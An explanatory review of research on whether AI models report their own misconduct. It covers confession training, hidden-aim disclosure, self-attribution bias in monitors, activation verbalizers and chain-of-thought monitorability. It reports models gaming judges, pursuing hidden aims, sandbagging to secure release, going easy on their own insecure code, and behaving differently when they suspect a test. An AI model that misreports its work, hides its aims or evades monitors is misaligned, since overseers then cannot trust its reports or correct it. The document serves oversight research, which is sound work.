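### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is one that admits no misconduct. How reassuring it is depends on how common misconduct is (b), how much of its misconduct the system reports (r) and how often it raises a false alarm about a good run (f):

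P(misconduct | clean report) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 2 percent of runs contain misconduct and that 3 percent of the others produce false alarms. The table compares two systems over 10,000 runs.

| | Reports 90% of its misconduct | Reports 20% of its misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, reported | 180 | 40 |
| Misconduct, not reported | 20 | 160 |
| No misconduct, false alarm | 294 | 294 |
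| No misconduct, clean report | 9,506 | 9,506 |
| Chance of misconduct after a clean report | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Chance of misconduct after an admission | 38% | 12% |

If the more candid system reports no misconduct, the overseer can lower the estimated chance of misconduct from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The same report from the other system lowers it only to about 1.7 percent.

The systems' clean reports could be identical, so overseers can't tell the systems apart without knowing r, the rate at which each one reports its own misconduct. They can estimate r only from cases where they have other evidence of misconduct. Even if a system admits to misconduct in 20 out of 20 such cases, its true reporting rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent.

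### Going easy on one's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured leniency by having ten models rate the same actions, either when a user presented them in a new conversation or when they appeared in the conversation as something the model had just written. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that it was their own. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

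When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it separated working code from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the code in a single response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because it rated failing code too highly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code in the same format, so the format alone does not explain the drop.

In one setting, the bias made models five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

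Developers can easily miss this problem if they test a monitor on stored examples written by another model or a person. The monitor may judge those examples accurately but be too lenient about its own actions once deployed. Presenting the action in a new conversation avoids most of the bias. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, though, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is uncertain.

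### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

Ordinary training scores an answer on many qualities at once, so an answer that hides a shortcut can earn more than one that admits it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
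2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. This score affects only the training of the confession. The reward for the answer stays the same, whatever the model admits.

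A model that cheated therefore keeps its reward for the answer and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, which could fool a careless judge. It admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

The confession judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests. It earns more on average by cheating. When it confesses, the comparison is different, and honesty pays if

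P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

Even if a denial would fool the judge half the time, the model can often do better by pointing to the line of code that cheats, because the judge can easily check it.

OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its failures. This is good support for the argument when the model can point to what it did wrong. The argument is weaker for misconduct that leaves little evidence, because a judge might accept a denial as readily as an admission.

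Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all test cases, not just those with misbehaviour, so it cannot replace 1 − r in the calculation above. The model would have failed to confess 8.8 percent of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in half the cases, and 44 percent if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

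According to OpenAI, most missed cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. Rewarding honesty does not help much with these, because the model honestly reports a mistaken belief.

Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a later training run. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had broken an instruction, rather than express uncertainty.

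Confessions seemed to get worse on one test of whether a model deliberately underperforms because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly give this reason. The introspection adapters similarly disclosed many of a model's habits but not the aim behind them.

A confession comes from the same model in the same conversation, so it can draw on activations from when the model wrote the answer. Barak and colleagues saw this as a possible advantage over an outside monitor but had not yet tested how much it helps. However, Khullar and colleagues found leniency in a similar arrangement. Training for honesty may counteract that leniency, but a fair test of this would compare these confessions with those of a fresh copy of the model that reads the same record.

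OpenAI calls the confession method a proof of concept, because the experiments used relatively little computation and data and the confessions were imperfect. Confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the questions in the confession honestly but fail to mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Training models to admit hidden aims

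Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit small errors will also admit something more serious. They took 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one in which the model answered correctly and then confirmed it, and one in which it answered incorrectly and then admitted it was wrong. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

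The researchers then gave the model long tasks, such as arranging travel for a group of visitors. They also instructed it to pursue another aim, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and to keep that aim secret. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model almost always admitted having one, with false admissions in no more than 1 percent of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden aims detected with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the aim's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

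The training made the model more willing to disclose its hidden aims, but the model still pursued them about as successfully as before.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained other versions on difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the effect disappeared when the admissions matched the correct answers but contradicted what the model seemed to believe, and much of it returned when they matched the model's mistaken beliefs. This suggests that the model learned to report what it believes rather than just repeat certain phrases.

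The aim was written in the model's instructions, so the experiment tested the model's willingness to disclose the aim more than its access to it. An overseer who could read those instructions would not need to ask. Li and colleagues warn that a model might pursue an aim it acquired in training without being able to put it into words. The training also made the model less obedient to its developer. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the model followed the developer 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. It may therefore have disclosed the aim partly because it was less inclined to obey the order to keep it secret.

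Interviews may come too late to prevent damage. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report their own misbehavior as it happens. They collected examples of agents pursuing a hidden task alongside the one the user requested, inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each action that served the hidden task, and trained the agents on the result.

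In 15 new test environments, the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 completed the hidden task undetected fell from 56 to 6 percent, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell from 41 to 9 percent. The agents almost never sent reports when behaving well. They also reported misconduct that nobody had instructed them to commit, although all their training examples involved instructed misconduct.

The method builds a habit of calling one tool and does not aim to make agents honest in general. An agent could lose or suppress that habit. When the researchers searched for instructions that would defeat each safeguard, neither the reports nor an outside monitor worked in every case. Using both worked best because they tended to miss different things.

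### Putting activations into words

Overseers can also check a self-report against the model's activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether the model represents a statement as false. A probe can answer only the question its designers chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. It uses three copies of the model:

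1. The first copy, which training leaves unchanged, processes a text, and software records its activation h at one position and layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to recreate the activation. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². If the reconstructor can recreate the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the same information. The measure of success is

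share of variation explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Before this training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French worsened the reconstruction only slightly. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts the researchers expected the activations to contain.

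The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so its output is close to a self-report. But it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, and it isn't rewarded for making the model look good.

Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Russian appeared in the tool's descriptions long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

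In another case involving a false report, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

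In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool also helped an AI investigator find a hidden aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model. With the tool, the investigator found this aim in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, even without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 percent.

### When the descriptions are wrong

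The verbalizer can confabulate too. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm them with other methods.

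These patterns come from checking statements about the input text, which anyone can read. Nobody can check statements about the model's beliefs this way, and the patterns may not apply to them. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could also infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

A related tool, an activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. It is easier to direct, but a leading question can prompt a plausible guess. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. If a tool mentions Russian without being asked about it, that is stronger evidence than a yes to a direct question.

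Compute also limits these checks. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a run of 50,000 tokens would take 25 million tokens. Overseers have to choose which positions to examine and may miss the important ones.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers usually measure how often a model reports its misconduct by testing it in situations designed to elicit misconduct. The results can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it reports 90 percent of its misconduct when it suspects a test and 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects 80 percent of the tests, the developers will measure a reporting rate of 76 percent. Using the other rates from earlier, they will conclude that a clean report leaves a 0.5 percent chance of misconduct. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the correct figure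 is 1.7 percent.

Suspicion could also make a model behave so well in tests that developers see few cases of misconduct to measure its reporting on.

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested without mentioning it. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, activation descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16 percent of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On a well-known set of programming problems, the figure was 26 percent. Anthropic found such signs in less than 1 percent of the real conversations it checked. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

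Asking a model whether it suspected a test is a weak check because the answer depends on the model's honesty. The question also prompts it to look back for clues it may have missed earlier. Activation descriptions avoid some of these problems, but they do not give the probability that the model assigned to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a case if any of 50 sampled positions showed signs of suspicion, so sampling more positions would generally have led them to count more cases.

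As expected, the measure rose when the researchers added a steering vector for being tested and fell when they subtracted it. Making the questions more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Developers could use the same interventions to test self-reports. If a model admits less misconduct when they suppress its suspicion that it is being tested, its ordinary test results overstate its candour.

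### Written reasoning as a check

Many overseers also rely on a model's written reasoning, which often reveals a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) presents models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because it means they cannot easily hide things from people who read it.

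By December, the evidence was less reassuring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to Phoenix, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

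Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. These tests did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

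When a model's reasoning becomes less informative about its final output, further training may slow or reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for informative reasoning. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models that had this problem, and also helped in models that did not. The method does not involve training against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things from that monitor.

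Confessions could become more valuable if written reasoning becomes less informative, because OpenAI found that they work even when a model writes no reasoning before its answer. But overseers would then have less evidence for checking whether a confession is accurate. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors a confession instead of the written reasoning, the monitors often did worse at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. The confessions came from a model trained to report when it broke instructions, and following a hint may not break any.

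### Using admissions without relying on silence

The best argument for self-reports is that they are easy to collect and can direct people to runs that are more likely to contain misconduct. In the earlier example of the system that reports 90 percent of its misconduct, people who check the 474 runs it flags will find 180 cases, compared with about 9 in 474 runs chosen at random. Even the system that reports only 20 percent is useful, since its 334 flagged runs contain 40 cases, compared with about 7 in a random sample of the same size. People can also check an admission against the files or the log without trusting the system.

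The main argument against relying on self-reports for runs that nobody checks is that a high average reporting rate can hide a complete failure to report the worst cases. Suppose the system reports all 180 minor shortcuts among the 200 cases but none of the 20 serious ones. Its overall reporting rate is 90 percent, but the chance of serious misconduct is 0.20 percent before the report and 0.21 percent after a clean one, so a clean report provides no reassurance about serious misconduct.

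How developers respond to confessions can also change a model's incentive to confess. Under the confession method, a confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, but developers will want to correct the behaviour it reveals. If they use confessions to decide which answers to penalise in later training, the model may learn to admit less. To keep confessions from affecting rewards, they would have to base penalties on other evidence of the misbehaviour.

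Overseers therefore need to check some clean runs as well as the flagged ones. A random sample of 300 clean runs would contain about 5 cases of misconduct if the system reports 20 percent of its misconduct, and fewer than 1 if it reports 90 percent. A sample of this size can expose a system that conceals most of its misconduct, if the checkers can recognise it. Detecting a problem as rare as the 20 serious cases would require a much larger sample, because they would turn up about once in every 476 clean runs.
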